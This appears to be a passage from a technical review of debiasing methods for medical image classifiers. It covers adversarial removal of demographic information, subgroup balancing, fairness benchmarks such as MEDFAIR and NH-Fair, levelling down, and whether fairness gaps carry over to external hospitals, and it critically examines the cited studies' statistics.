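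- Effective: I(A; R) > I(A; R′) = 0 in the training data.
- Harmless: I(Y; R′) = I(Y; X_Z, X_A) in the test data.

A method is effective if it removes demographic information that plain training would have encoded. It is harmless if the new representation predicts the label Y as well as the whole image could.

The proof starts from the observation that R′ cannot use X_A, because X_A reveals the group. Plain training, on the other hand, uses X_A only if it helps to predict the label once X_Z is known. A method can therefore be effective only if X_A helps in the training data. The information in the whole image is

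I(Y; X_Z, X_A) = I(Y; X_Z) + I(Y; X_A | X_Z)

and R′ can contain at most the first term. A method can therefore be harmless only if the second term is zero, which means that X_A does not help in the test data. If the training and test data have the same distribution, X_A cannot help in one and be useless in the other, so no method is both effective and harmless.

Suppose that, in the two groups with prevalences of 30% and 10%, a shadow on the scan is four times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones. For new patients from the same hospital, a patient with the shadow has a 63% risk of being ill in group 1 and a 31% risk in group 2. A network that ignored all signs of the group would give both patients 50%. That estimate would be correct for both at a hospital where 20% of each group is ill, so the network would do better there than one that used the group.

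The argument assumes that plain training encodes every feature that helps to predict the label and nothing else, which would require unlimited training data. A network trained on too few examples may pick up group features that happen to fit the training patients, and removing those features could then improve predictions even on test data from the same source. According to the paper, this probably doesn't matter for large networks trained on large datasets, but many medical datasets are small.

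The second step also fails if X_Z identifies the disease perfectly and prevalence differs between the groups. X_A then adds no information about the disease, yet the plain representation still carries information about the group because it contains the diagnosis. The conclusion still holds, because a harmless representation would also have to contain the diagnosis and so could not be independent of the group.

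### Removal under three kinds of added bias

The same paper tested the argument in 660 training runs, which covered the eleven combinations that Jones and colleagues used in 2023, four versions of each dataset, three training methods and five repetitions. The methods were plain training, the adversarial method of Kim and colleagues and the class-conditional method CFair. One version of each dataset was unaltered. In the other three, the researchers altered the data for half of the ill patients in one group, which was women, non-White patients, patients aged 60 or over, or people with darker skin. The test images were never altered.

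| Added bias | Change to half of the group's ill patients | Adversarial method compared with plain training |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Less sharp images | More accurate for the affected group if separability was high |
| Prevalence | Removed from the training data | Little benefit |
| Labelling | Marked as healthy | Little benefit |

With no added bias, the adversarial method was about as accurate as plain training or less accurate, in both groups and for all eleven combinations. This agrees with the proof. The drop in accuracy was largest where separability was low, possibly because weak signs of the group are harder to separate from signs of the disease.

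The adversarial method's effect also depended on separability under the added biases. On average across the three kinds of bias, it raised accuracy in the affected group and kept it about the same in the other group when separability was high, but made predictions considerably worse for both groups when separability was low. The trend was statistically significant, and CFair showed the same pattern.

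Blurring is also the bias that adversarial removal should handle best, because it leaves a visible mark in the image, which wrong labels do not. In the damaged training data, a blurred image always comes from an ill patient in the affected group. A network can therefore learn to detect disease from the blur and then miss ill patients in that group whose images are sharp. An adversary discourages the network from encoding the blur, which leaves the real signs of disease for it to use.

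However, the trend with separability could partly reflect the kind of image or the size of the dataset, because all six combinations above 0.9 come from two collections of chest X-rays, while the five below it come from skin and retina images. The researchers also used one adversary strength for every dataset, which may have been too high for some of them. Treating 0.9 as a general cut-off above which removal is worth trying would therefore be risky.

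### Skewed numbers of patients

Other experiments leave the images and labels unchanged and vary only the number of patients from each group. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, selected training images from a public archive of 35,884 skin lesions. They used linear programming to find the largest sets with exactly the proportions they wanted. Seven sets ranged from only men to only women. Of three others, one contained mostly younger patients, one had equal numbers in five age ranges, and one contained mostly older patients. Half of the lesions in each set were malignant, and the test sets were balanced.

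One study compared three ways of training a network to recognise malignant lesions. Single-task training taught the network only that task. Reinforcing multi-task training added a second output that predicted the patient's sex or age, to encourage the network to encode that attribute. Adversarial training was used to discourage the network from encoding it. With five repetitions, the comparison took 105 runs for sex and 45 for age.

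Overall AUROC in the sex experiments was between 0.79 and 0.85, and no method was clearly best. When men made up 75% or more of the training patients, all three methods did better on men. With plain or reinforcing training, performance was about equal for men and women when the sexes were balanced or when women made up 75% or 95% of the patients. But the adversarial network still did better on men at 75% women.

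When all the training patients were women, single-task training did better on women, while the other two methods did equally well on both sexes. Removing or reinforcing information about sex cannot explain this, because a network cannot learn to predict an attribute that never varies. Raumanns and colleagues note this limit, but their accounts of where the adversary helped differ from one part of the paper to another. They also tuned the settings for single-task training and reused them for the other methods, and they wrote the adversarial version with different software. They ran only five repetitions and no significance tests, so small differences between the methods mean little.

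They suggest that reinforcing training reduces bias only if the second output learns to recognise sex. Their measurements do not fit this suggestion well. The second output's AUROC was 0.73 with balanced data, 0.64 with 95% men and 0.61 with 95% women. It was least able to recognise sex with 95% women, yet the network did equally well on both sexes in that case.

For age, all three methods did best on patients aged 50 or under, whichever ages dominated the training data, and results generally worsened with age. Balancing the data did not remove the gap. Raumanns and colleagues think wrinkles, uneven pigment and visible blood vessels make lesions harder to judge in older skin. The training set of mostly older patients had only 2,348 images, compared with 4,740 in the mostly younger one, so the experiment was a weak test of whether a larger share of older patients would help.

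The researchers then applied the trained networks, without changes, to 1,179 smartphone photographs from Brazil and 1,011 images from Italy taken with a dermatoscope, the magnifying instrument used for the training images. Performance fell on both sets, more so on the smartphone photographs. In the Brazilian data, the networks still performed best on the youngest patients. The Italian data did not include age.

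The pattern for sex carried over less well. On the Italian images, results for men and women were closer together than in the original tests, whatever the mix of training patients. In both external collections, adversarial networks trained mostly on women did better on women than on men, which they had not done on the archive's own images. A method's same-source gap between the sexes was therefore a poor predictor of its gap elsewhere.

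In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked why some groups benefit from more training data and others do not. They took trained networks and trained them further on eleven sets of equal size, in which a group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. In the Boston X-rays, accuracy on older patients was the same whether or not this second stage included them. In a collection of skin images, accuracy on images from one source was almost 10% lower when the second stage included none from that source.

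The distance between the groups in the network's existing representation was a better predictor of how much a group would benefit than the group's rarity in the first stage or its initial performance, neither of which was reliable. Alloula and colleagues proved one direction of this relationship: if patients with the same label have nearly the same distribution of representations in both groups, retraining the last layer on a different mix of groups cannot change either group's accuracy much.

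The distance between groups in a network is different from how separable they are in the images. A network trained to predict age from the Boston X-rays can do so with an AUROC of 0.93, yet the share of older patients made no difference to the disease network. Before paying to collect more data from a group, a developer could measure the distance in the network they intend to use.

### Groups that match the cause of the bias

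Equalising the numbers also fails if the developer balances the wrong thing. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* shows this with an experiment in which the presence of a pacemaker matched the diagnosis more often in one sex than in the other. Alloula and colleagues modelled the experiment on a real case, in which a chest X-ray network performed better on one sex and resampling by sex did not help. Researchers later found that the network used chest drains and ECG wires as shortcuts, and that men and women differed in how often they had them. Once the test data were balanced for these objects, the network performed equally well on both sexes.

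The plain network's results on X-rays show how a same-source test can point to the wrong groups.

| | Same-source validation data | Unbiased test data |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 89.8% | 65.9% |
| Gap between the sexes | 11.6 points | 5.2 points |
| Gap between patients with and without a pacemaker | 5.8 points | 22.0 points |

On data with the same bias as the training set, the gap between the sexes was twice the gap for pacemakers. A developer who tested only on that data would have tried to fix the gap between the sexes, even though the pacemaker gap was four times as large as the gap between the sexes on the unbiased data.

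Alloula and colleagues trained 306 models with many different definitions of the groups. Grouping at random usually lowered AUROC, as did grouping by the observed attribute, so the methods can reduce performance even when the groups are meaningless.

To explain the differences, they calculated how close each grouping could bring the training data to the unbiased test data. The next table shows this calculation for resampling. Its first four rows give each type of patient's share of the training weight, where "match" means the pacemaker agrees with the diagnosis. The last row gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

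| | Original, or balanced by sex | Balanced by pacemaker and diagnosis | Balanced by all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sex, match | 47.5% | 27.1% | 25% |
| First sex, no match | 2.5% | 10% | 25% |
| Second sex, match | 40% | 22.9% | 25% |
| Second sex, no match | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| Divergence from the test data | 0.527 | 0.113 | 0 |

Balancing by sex changes nothing, because each sex already makes up half of the patients. Balancing by pacemaker and diagnosis removes the shortcut but leaves four times as many non-matching patients of the second sex as of the first. Adding sex to the grouping corrects this imbalance, which is consistent with the slightly better results that Alloula and colleagues obtained when they balanced by all three.

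Across groupings, the divergence correlated strongly with AUROC on the test data, with coefficients from 0.73 to 0.97. But most groupings had a divergence of about 0.11 or 0.53, so the correlation mainly reflects whether a grouping included the shortcut. Calculating the divergence also requires knowing what the unbiased data look like, and a hospital whose data have a real bias does not know this.

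Choosing the right kind of group mattered more than having exact group labels. Splitting the groups more finely did no harm. When the researchers corrupted half of the pacemaker-and-diagnosis labels, accuracy in the worse-off group, averaged over the datasets, was still 74.1%, compared with 70.5% for plain training and 77.9% with correct labels.

Just Train Twice (JTT) needs no group labels for training, but its results still depended on which groups were used to choose its settings. When Alloula and colleagues chose the settings by overall validation accuracy, JTT's AUROC on the X-rays was 0.734, about the same as the 0.740 of plain training. Choosing them by performance in the pacemaker-and-diagnosis groups raised it to 0.791. Here, though, groups based on sex and diagnosis did just as well. Grouping by all three attributes, which had worked best for weighting the training data, gave the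 worst result, 0.682.

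## Benchmarks that compare debiasing with plain training

Researchers who propose a debiasing method usually show that it beats plain training, but this is weak evidence that the method will help on other datasets. They choose the datasets and the fairness measure, and a method can do well on one measure and badly on another, as Fair Mixup did in Jin and colleagues' comparison. They may also tune their own method more carefully than the baseline, or pick the final model by a rule that favours their method. A benchmark reduces these problems by running many methods on many datasets under one procedure.

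### Choosing the final model

Training a network with different settings produces many candidate models, and researchers have to pick one to report. Suppose plain training with three learning rates gives the models below, and 80% of the patients belong to the larger group.

| | Accuracy, larger group | Accuracy, smaller group | Overall accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92% | 80% | 89.6% | 12 points |
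| Model B | 90% | 84% | 88.8% | 6 points |
| Model C | 86% | 85% | 85.8% | 1 point |

Choosing by overall accuracy gives model A, and choosing by worst-group accuracy gives model C. A third rule, distance to optimal (DTO), is to choose the model closest to a hypothetical one with the best accuracy found for each group, here 92% and 85%. This gives model B, at a distance of 2.2, compared with 5 for A and 6 for C.

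If a paper chose its baseline by overall accuracy and its own method by worst-group accuracy, the method could appear to close almost the whole gap even if it did nothing. *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) listed the selection rules in 17 earlier fairness papers. Five stated no rule, and the others used several different ones. One benchmark reported the best test result for each measure, which lets the test data influence the choice of model.

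### MEDFAIR

Zong and colleagues compared eleven training methods on ten medical image datasets, including X-rays, skin images, retinal photographs, and CT and MRI scans. The methods were plain training, eight debiasing methods, and two methods, SWAD and SAM, that come from research on making networks work on new kinds of data and use no group labels. SWAD averages the network's parameters over many training steps. SAM looks for parameters that can change slightly without raising the loss much. They trained over 7,000 models, using 6,800 hours of GPU time.

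The researchers first applied three selection rules to plain training alone: overall performance, DTO and worst-group performance. Choosing by worst-group performance gave a significantly better rank for worst-group AUROC than choosing by overall performance, without a significant loss in overall AUROC. Worst-group AUROC rose in 14 of the 18 combinations of dataset and attribute, but on the two large X-ray collections, from Stanford and Boston, it rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 points, where 100 is a perfect ranking. The largest changes, from a gain of 8.0 points to a loss of 6.8, came from collections of fewer than 600 scans, where the validation set contained only a few dozen.

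Zong and colleagues then used the worst-group rule for every method. The table gives each method's average rank across the 18 combinations on same-source tests, where 1 is the best of the eleven.

| Method | Overall AUROC | Worst-group AUROC | AUROC gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 4.63 | 5.12 | 5.64 |
| Resampling | 5.52 | 6.13 | 7.49 |
| Separate output layers | 6.72 | 7.10 | 6.48 |
| LAFTR | 5.25 | 4.55 | 5.58 |
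| CFair | 6.22 | 6.60 | 6.38 |
| Mutual-information penalty | 7.80 | 7.05 | 5.64 |
| EnD | 8.33 | 8.19 | 5.35 |
| Orthogonal disentanglement | 4.74 | 4.79 | 5.71 |
| GroupDRO | 6.32 | 5.69 | 5.20 |
| SWAD | 2.80 | 2.79 | 6.41 |
| SAM | 7.67 | 7.83 | 6.35 |

No method was significantly better than plain training on any of the three measures. SWAD ranked first for overall and worst-group AUROC, but below plain training for the gap. It improved predictions generally and sometimes helped the better-served group more.

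The result was the same in external tests. These tests applied networks trained on Stanford X-rays to X-rays of Boston patients, or the reverse, and networks trained on brain scans from one type of scanner to scans from another. Some methods that ranked above plain training on same-source tests ranked below it on external tests.

Tuning is unlikely to explain why plain training did so well, but it may have contributed. Each method had 20 tuning trials per combination of dataset and attribute. Plain training had only the learning rate to tune, while orthogonal disentanglement had five settings.

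The choice of measure also limits what the result shows. Zong and colleagues reported error rates, but their main statistical tests used AUROC. Under plain training on the Stanford X-rays, the AUROC gap was 0.02 points between the sexes and 0.16 points between White and non-White patients, so a debiasing method had almost no AUROC gap to correct. It could still have narrowed a gap in error rates at a particular threshold, which AUROC does not measure.

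### What a non-significant result means

"No significant difference" means that the data did not rule out chance, so the true effect may still be positive. The size of the difference needed for significance shows how much a benchmark could have missed. For eleven methods and 18 combinations, the standard formula for the test that Zong and colleagues used requires two average ranks to differ by at least

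3.22 · √(11 · 12 / (6 · 18)) ≈ 3.56

The constant 3.22 depends on the number of methods and the usual 5% significance level. Plain training had an average rank of 5.12 for worst-group AUROC, so to beat it significantly a method needed an average rank of 1.56 or better, which means coming first or second almost every time.

SWAD ranked 2.33 places better than plain training. If the researchers had planned from the start to compare only these two methods, a difference of 2.17 places would have been enough. A stricter requirement is sensible when comparing many methods, because the best one may have come out ahead by chance, but the result leaves open whether SWAD helps. The 18 combinations came from only nine collections, often with the same images grouped by a different attribute, so they provide less independent evidence than the formula assumes.

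A method's average result can also hide opposite effects on different datasets. On one small collection of brain scans, resampling raised AUROC in the worse-off sex from 78.5 to 88.5, though the collection's size means this gain may be partly luck. On the Stanford X-rays, resampling lowered AUROC in the worst-off age group from 78.4 to 61.2. Zong and colleagues suggest that each method addresses one cause of bias, such as a shortage of examples or a shortcut, while real datasets combine several. If so, a method could help on a particular dataset yet do no better than plain training on average.

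### NH-Fair and the effect of tuning

A more recent benchmark, NH-Fair, gave each method more tuning. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared 13 methods with plain training on seven image datasets. Four of the datasets contain photographs of people, two contain images of skin and one contains images of birds. The researchers tried 100 to 200 settings for each method on each dataset, using over 10,000 GPU hours. They tested only on held-out images from the same datasets.

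They chose the plain model by DTO. For each other method, they chose the model with the smallest gap among those that improved performance in both groups on the validation data. If there were none, they accepted a model that helped the worse-off group at the other's expense. Failing that, they accepted a model that harmed both groups but stayed as close as possible to plain training.

Improvements on the validation data often did not carry over to the test data, even though the hospital and population did not change. Tan and colleagues sorted the models by whether they helped both groups, one group or neither, and only 49 of 90 cases fell in the same category in validation and testing. DFR, which retrains a network's last layer, helped both groups on all seven validation sets but on only two test sets. The 12 methods other than RandAugment, the augmentation method, improved test performance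 in both groups in 22 of 83 cases.

Some ordinary training choices had effects as large as those of debiasing. The choice of optimizer, the algorithm that updates the network's parameters, usually mattered more than batch size or network size. On Fitz17k, a collection of skin images grouped by skin tone, the baseline in the main comparison had a worst-group AUROC of 88.4. Plain training with another optimizer, AdamW, reached 90.5, better than 12 of the 13 other methods and almost identical to the remaining one. Those methods might also have improved with AdamW, but the researchers tuned them with only two older optimizers. So even in a carefully tuned benchmark, a method may gain one or two points over the baseline only because the baseline could still be improved.

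Results also depend on the dataset. Waterbirds is a set of bird photographs whose creators placed most waterbirds on water backgrounds and most landbirds on land. The task is to recognise the type of bird, and the background stands in for the demographic group. DFR raised accuracy for the worse-off background from 84.2% to 89.1%. On FairFace, a set of face photographs grouped by sex, it lowered accuracy for the worse-off group from 66.3% to 62.5%. Several other methods also did much better on birds than on people. Tan and colleagues warn that tests with such artificial shortcuts can make debiasing look easier than it is.

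### Evidence of levelling down

Two studies from 2022 found that methods which equalise performance across groups often do so by making predictions worse. One of them, *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022), compared nine methods. Those that achieved equal performance did so by worsening it for every group. Methods designed to help the worst-off group did no better than balancing the data.

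Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) studied large image networks in *Leveling down in computer vision*. According to Zong and colleagues, they found that fairness methods typically closed gaps by lowering performance in the better-served group, and often left both groups worse off. This differs from many earlier results on tabular data, where the models were too small to fit all their training examples.

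NH-Fair's results on HAM10000, a collection of about 10,000 skin images, show the same trade-off. The task was to recognise malignant lesions, and the groups were younger and older patients. A score of 100 for equalized odds or demographic parity means no gap between the groups on that measure.

| Method | Overall AUROC | Worst-group AUROC | AUROC gap | Equalized odds score | Parity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
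| Plain training | 88.4 | 84.7 | 4.1 | 86.8 | 81.5 |
| GapReg | 85.0 | 82.6 | 3.1 | 98.2 | 96.7 |
| MCDP penalty | 83.0 | 80.3 | 3.1 | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| OxonFair | 88.5 | 83.8 | 5.5 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| Bias Mimicking | 89.5 | 86.5 | 3.0 | 85.7 | 78.4 |

GapReg, which penalises differences between groups, nearly eliminated the equalized-odds gap. It also narrowed the AUROC gap by a point, but only because AUROC fell by about 3.1 points in the better-served group and 2.1 in the other. Bias Mimicking improved AUROC in both groups but scored slightly worse than plain training on equalized odds. Either method could therefore look better in a benchmark that reported only one of these measures, depending on which it was.

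Exactly how much GapReg worsened results on this dataset is uncertain. Across the five runs, worst-group AUROC had a standard deviation of 2.0 points for plain training and 3.7 for GapReg, so chance could explain the drop. The equalized odds score for plain training also appears as 88.2 in another of the paper's tables. But GapReg lowered test performance in both groups on five of the seven datasets, although some declines were small, and it did not improve both groups on any dataset.

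The MCDP penalty's near-perfect fairness scores probably hide a larger loss of diagnostic performance. Malignancy is much more common among the older patients, and when prevalence differs between groups, a model that nearly satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds can hardly separate ill patients from healthy ones (see "Requiring both kinds of invariance"). On average, the parity gap with MCDP was 0.4 points, and the larger of its error-rate gaps was at most one point. If prevalence differs by 15 points between the age groups, the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by only about nine points.

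The 15-point figure is an assumption, but it is consistent with Zong and colleagues' counts for the same collection, in which malignancy is below 10% in every age band under 60 and at least 24% in every band above it. With such a small difference between the two rates, the model's positive and negative calls would be almost useless. Its AUROC of 83.0 is compatible with this, because a network that ranked lesions well but called nearly all of them benign would get similar results. The same calculation for OxonFair, which sets thresholds on a finished model, gives a limit of about 14 points, even though its overall AUROC was as high as plain training's.

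### The case for RandAugment

Tan and colleagues recommend trying augmentation before specialised debiasing methods. They prefer RandAugment, which they say "consistently delivers parity gains without sacrificing utility". In the table, performance is AUROC for the two skin datasets and accuracy for the others.

| Dataset and groups | Worst group, plain | Worst group, RandAugment | Gap, plain | Gap, RandAugment |
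|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, sex | 83.76 | 83.89 | 6.76 | 6.80 |
| UTKFace, race | 91.78 | 92.19 | 2.26 | 2.34 |
| FairFace, sex | 66.34 | 67.69 | 0.87 | 1.44 |
| Facet, sex | 64.25 | 64.94 | 4.31 | 3.78 |
| HAM10000, age | 84.67 | 84.67 | 4.11 | 4.99 |
| Fitz17k, skin tone | 88.39 | 90.15 | 2.92 | 2.51 |
| Waterbirds, background | 84.20 | 84.52 | 2.87 | 3.14 |

These figures support the claim about performance, since average performance rose on all seven datasets and the worst-off group did at least as well on each. They do not support the claim of consistent parity gains. The gap narrowed on only two datasets, and the equalized odds score improved on four, fell slightly on two and stayed the same on one. RandAugment is better described as a way to improve predictions for everyone, which may be more useful to patients than a smaller gap.

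Most of the improvements were also small. The worst-group gain exceeded the usual variation between runs only on FairFace and Fitz17k, and on Fitz17k plain training with AdamW gained slightly more. Tan and colleagues also combined RandAugment with three debiasing methods. The combination with GroupDRO had a smaller gap and a better worst-group result than plain training on UTKFace, but a slightly lower worst-group AUROC on HAM10000.

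The rule for selecting models also affected these results. When the researchers chose the RandAugment model by overall performance instead of by their fairness rule, worst-group AUROC on HAM10000 was 85.3 instead of 84.7, and the gap was smaller. In MEDFAIR, a rule that considered groups had usually helped. The more complicated fairness rule used here did worse, perhaps because the validation set had only about 1,000 images, few of them malignant.

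None of this establishes that RandAugment helps outside the training source, and in Ktena and colleagues' external test on skin images it did not.

### Large vision-language models

Models trained on huge collections of images and text might have smaller gaps because they learn from more varied data. Tan and colleagues tested CLIP, BLIP-2, LLaVA-1.6, Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 Scout without training them on the tasks. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the results may not describe current systems.

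The table compares some of them with the small network from the main benchmark. The hair task was to recognise wavy hair, with men and women as groups. The sex task was to recognise a person's sex, with White and non-White people as groups.

| Model | Hair, accuracy | Hair, gap | Sex, accuracy | Sex, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, plain training | 86.6% | 6.8 points | 92.8% | 2.3 points |
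| CLIP | 74.1% | 16.0 points | 96.7% | 1.9 points |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 44.8% | 20.8 points | 97.1% | 1.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 68.8% | 4.7 points | 96.8% | 2.4 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.0% | 4.5 points | 97.3% | 0.9 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 83.7% | 7.6 points | 97.0% | 1.7 points |

Larger models did not reliably have smaller gaps. From the smallest to the largest version, the average gap over five datasets grew from 3.9 to 7.3 points for LLaVA-1.6 but shrank from 10.5 to 3.2 points for Gemma 3. Accuracy rose in both cases.

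The wording of the question could matter more than the size of the model. Asking the middle-sized Gemma 3 model about wavy hair in three ways gave gaps of 1.8, 3.9 and 23.6 points. Most other models varied less, but a single wording is not enough to measure a model's gap.

These tests provide little medical evidence. The researchers did not test the four families of conversational models on skin images, because those models do not give the calibrated probabilities needed for AUROC. CLIP did hardly better than guessing on HAM10000, with an AUROC of 52. Two debiasing methods left its AUROC at 52 and 53, so their smaller gaps are of no practical use.

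### Models that track students' knowledge

*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, September 2026) tested two common debiasing methods on knowledge tracing, a task far from medical imaging. In knowledge tracing, a model uses a student's earlier answers to predict whether the next one will be correct. Teaching software can use these predictions to decide what the student should practise.

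The researchers compared plain training with reweighing and with adversarial training with gradient reversal. They trained four kinds of deep network on two datasets. Eedi contains 15.9 million answers to mathematics questions from 118,971 students, and OULAD contains 166,875 assessment results from 19,822 students at the Open University.

They measured bias with ABROCA, the area between two groups' ROC curves. An ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. If two groups' curves cross, their AUROCs can be equal, but ABROCA still detects the difference between the curves.

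On Eedi, all four networks predicted less accurately for students whose records showed financial disadvantage, such as eligibility for free school meals. ABROCA was 0.018 for three networks and 0.023 for the fourth. On OULAD, ABROCA between men and women was 0.015 to 0.019. Neither debiasing method changed any of these values by more than 0.0015, except that the adversary reduced ABROCA for the AKT network on OULAD from 0.019 to 0.004. AKT's overall AUROC also fell, from 0.839 to 0.711.

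These results are better evidence of a negligible effect than a non-significant rank difference is. Dang and colleagues repeatedly resampled the OULAD students and compared the debiased and plain versions of each network on the same sample. For three of the networks, the 95% interval for reweighing's effect on ABROCA was as narrow as ±0.0003. A useful reduction would be well outside that range, at least for the networks they trained. Retraining from another random starting point could change ABROCA by about 0.003, so a single run could not reliably show a smaller benefit.

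The collapsed AKT network's ABROCA fell by about three-quarters, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.20) because the network's poor predictions made the measurement noisy. Testing only for significance would not have distinguished this large drop from the tiny effects of reweighing.

The choice of ABROCA also limits the conclusion. Reweighing mainly counteracts differences in how often each group answers correctly, and this can shift one group's scores relative to the other's. If every score in a group shifts by the same amount, the order of the scores and the group's ROC curve stay the same. Reweighing could therefore change the gap in error rates at a fixed threshold without changing ABROCA.

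The adversary's failure is also hard to interpret. At full strength, it did no better than chance at identifying the students' groups. Dang and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks' representations contained little information about the groups and that the bias had another source. But Elazar and Goldberg found that newly trained probes can recover information even after an adversary's accuracy has fallen to chance, and Dang and colleagues did not report training any.

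Network design mattered more than either debiasing method. On Eedi, AKT had the highest AUROC, 0.807, and the largest ABROCA. It was the only network that learned the difficulty of each question. When the researchers removed this feature, AUROC fell to 0.766 and ABROCA to 0.018, about the same as for the other networks. They conclude that AKT's accuracy came partly to the detriment of disadvantaged students. But AKT almost certainly predicted better for both groups than the other networks did, because its overall AUROC was four to five points higher, while its AUROC gap between disadvantaged students and others was only about half a point larger.

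## Tests on hospitals and datasets the model has not seen

A developer can narrow a fairness gap on patients from the training collection, but a hospital that installs the model needs the gap to stay narrow on its own patients. In their 2024 study of medical images, Yang and colleagues tested whether it does by training 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston and applying them, without retraining, to five other collections.

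### Results at the training hospital

Each network learned to recognise one of four labels: "no finding", fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart. For each label, the researchers tried to reduce the gap for age, sex, race, or sex and race combined. They compared plain training with resampling, GroupDRO, the adversarial methods DANN and CDANN, and a method that ignores groups and averages the network's parameters over many training steps. They trained every combination with 12 settings, three times each, for a total of 4 × 4 × 6 × 12 × 3 = 3,456 networks.

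The conditions are much more common in some of the collections than in others.

| Collection | Images | No finding | Collapsed lung | Race recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (training) | 357,167 | 39.8% | 3.4% | Yes |
| Stanford | 222,792 | 10.0% | 8.7% | Yes |
| NIH, Bethesda | 112,120 | 53.8% | 4.7% | No |
| SIIM, Bethesda | 11,582 | – | 28.4% | No |
| Alicante, Spain | 144,478 | 34.9% | 0.3% | No |
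| Hanoi, Vietnam | 6,354 | 41.2% | 0.7% | No |

The fairness gap was the difference between two groups in the rate of missed illness, meaning false negatives for the three diseases and false positives for "no finding". For age, the groups were patients aged 80 or over and those under 40.

Plain training left gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups on new Boston patients. The gap for an enlarged heart was 20 points. Some networks trained with GroupDRO or DANN closed that 20-point gap and had about the same AUROC as networks trained plainly. Results were similar for other diseases and attributes, and for networks trained on 14 labels at once.

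Yang and colleagues found that, among networks that predicted "no finding", those with smaller error-rate gaps between groups had larger gaps in calibration error, the average distance between the predicted risk and the actual frequency of the outcome. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race and −0.45 for sex and race combined. The theorems on calibration imply such a conflict when prevalence differs between groups. The networks with smaller error-rate gaps also had lower average precision.

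Differences in disease prevalence explained only part of the original gaps. When Yang and colleagues balanced the Boston test set so that prevalence was equal in every combination of age and race, some gaps shrank, but significant ones remained.

Networks with more demographic encoding tended to have larger gaps. The correlation ranged from 0.59 for a collapsed lung and sex to 0.82 for "no finding" and age. The networks were trained with different methods and settings, which could have affected encoding and fairness separately, so the correlation does not show that encoding caused the gaps. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* comes closer to a causal test. It used LEACE to erase linear information about sex, race and age from existing representations of Stanford X-rays, and underdiagnosis gaps between age groups became smaller. However, the test patients came from the same collection as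 the training patients, and the researchers had also used them to calculate the erasure.

### Accuracy carried over more reliably than fairness

Networks with a high AUROC in Boston generally had a high AUROC elsewhere, but their fairness gaps were much less predictable. For each of the 16 combinations of label and attribute, Yang and colleagues calculated the correlation between a network's gap in Boston and its gap on the five external datasets combined.

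| Correlation between Boston gap and external gap | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Negative | 5 |
| Positive but below 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 or above | 8 |

For fluid around the lungs and age, the correlation was 0.98, so a developer who picked the fairest network in Boston would also have picked one of the fairest for the other hospitals. For a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, the correlation was −0.50. Networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, so choosing the network with the smallest gap in Boston would probably have been worse than choosing at random.

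The best trade-offs between AUROC and fairness did not carry over reliably either. For detecting an enlarged heart, many of the networks with the smallest racial gap at a given AUROC in Boston no longer had the best trade-off on the external data.

The race results come from a single external hospital, Stanford, because only its records include race. According to the paper, the researchers chose the decision threshold separately for each dataset to maximise the F1 score. If they also did this for the external datasets, the test was easier than real use in one respect, because a hospital would need its own labelled scans to set a threshold this way.

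### Where an external gap comes from

AUROC can carry over while fairness does not because a fairness gap is a difference between two error rates, and both can change at a new hospital. If each rate changes by several points, a gap of one or two points can easily disappear, grow or reverse. Yang and colleagues split an external gap into parts:

external gap = same-source gap + change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate

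In the earlier example of a network trained at Stanford and tested in Boston, the false positive rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men. If the rate at Stanford was 0.1 points higher for women than for men, the external gap is

0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 = 3.2 points

which is the figure that Yang and colleagues report. They give the Stanford gap as −0.1, however. If they had subtracted the men's rate from the women's at both hospitals, the external gap would be 3.0 points, and rounding is unlikely to explain the difference. The minus sign probably means that they subtracted in the opposite order for Stanford. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, since the Stanford gap was close to zero in either case.

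In this example, the move to Boston produced 3.1 of the 3.2 points. A debiasing method that eliminated the Stanford gap would have reduced the Boston gap by only 0.1 points, unless it also changed how the network responded to the new hospital's scans. Across the other labels and attributes, unequal changes in the groups' error rates also made up a large part of the external gap. The formula is arithmetic that holds for any two groups, so it shows which group's error rate changed but not why.

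### Choosing a model before testing it elsewhere

If the gap in Boston is an unreliable guide, a developer needs another way to choose a network. Yang and colleagues compared eight selection rules that use only Boston data. They excluded networks whose AUROC was more than 5% below that of the best plainly trained network. They then compared each rule's choice with the network that had the smallest gap on the external data, which a developer could not identify in advance.

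This gave 42 settings, each a combination of an external collection, a label and an attribute. Judging by the available labels and attributes, 16 came from Stanford, eight each from NIH, Alicante and Hanoi, and two from SIIM. On average, choosing the network with the least demographic encoding led to a smaller external gap than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. The researchers also compared the networks with the smallest Boston gap from each training method, and DANN's had the smallest average external gap.

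Yang and colleagues report extremely small P values for these results, such as 1.86 × 10⁻¹¹⁷ for DANN compared with plain training. They used a one-tailed rank-sum test, which measures how consistently the values in one set are lower than those in another. With 42 settings, this test cannot produce a P value that small. Even if all 42 values for DANN were lower than all 42 for plain training, P would be about 6 × 10⁻²⁵.

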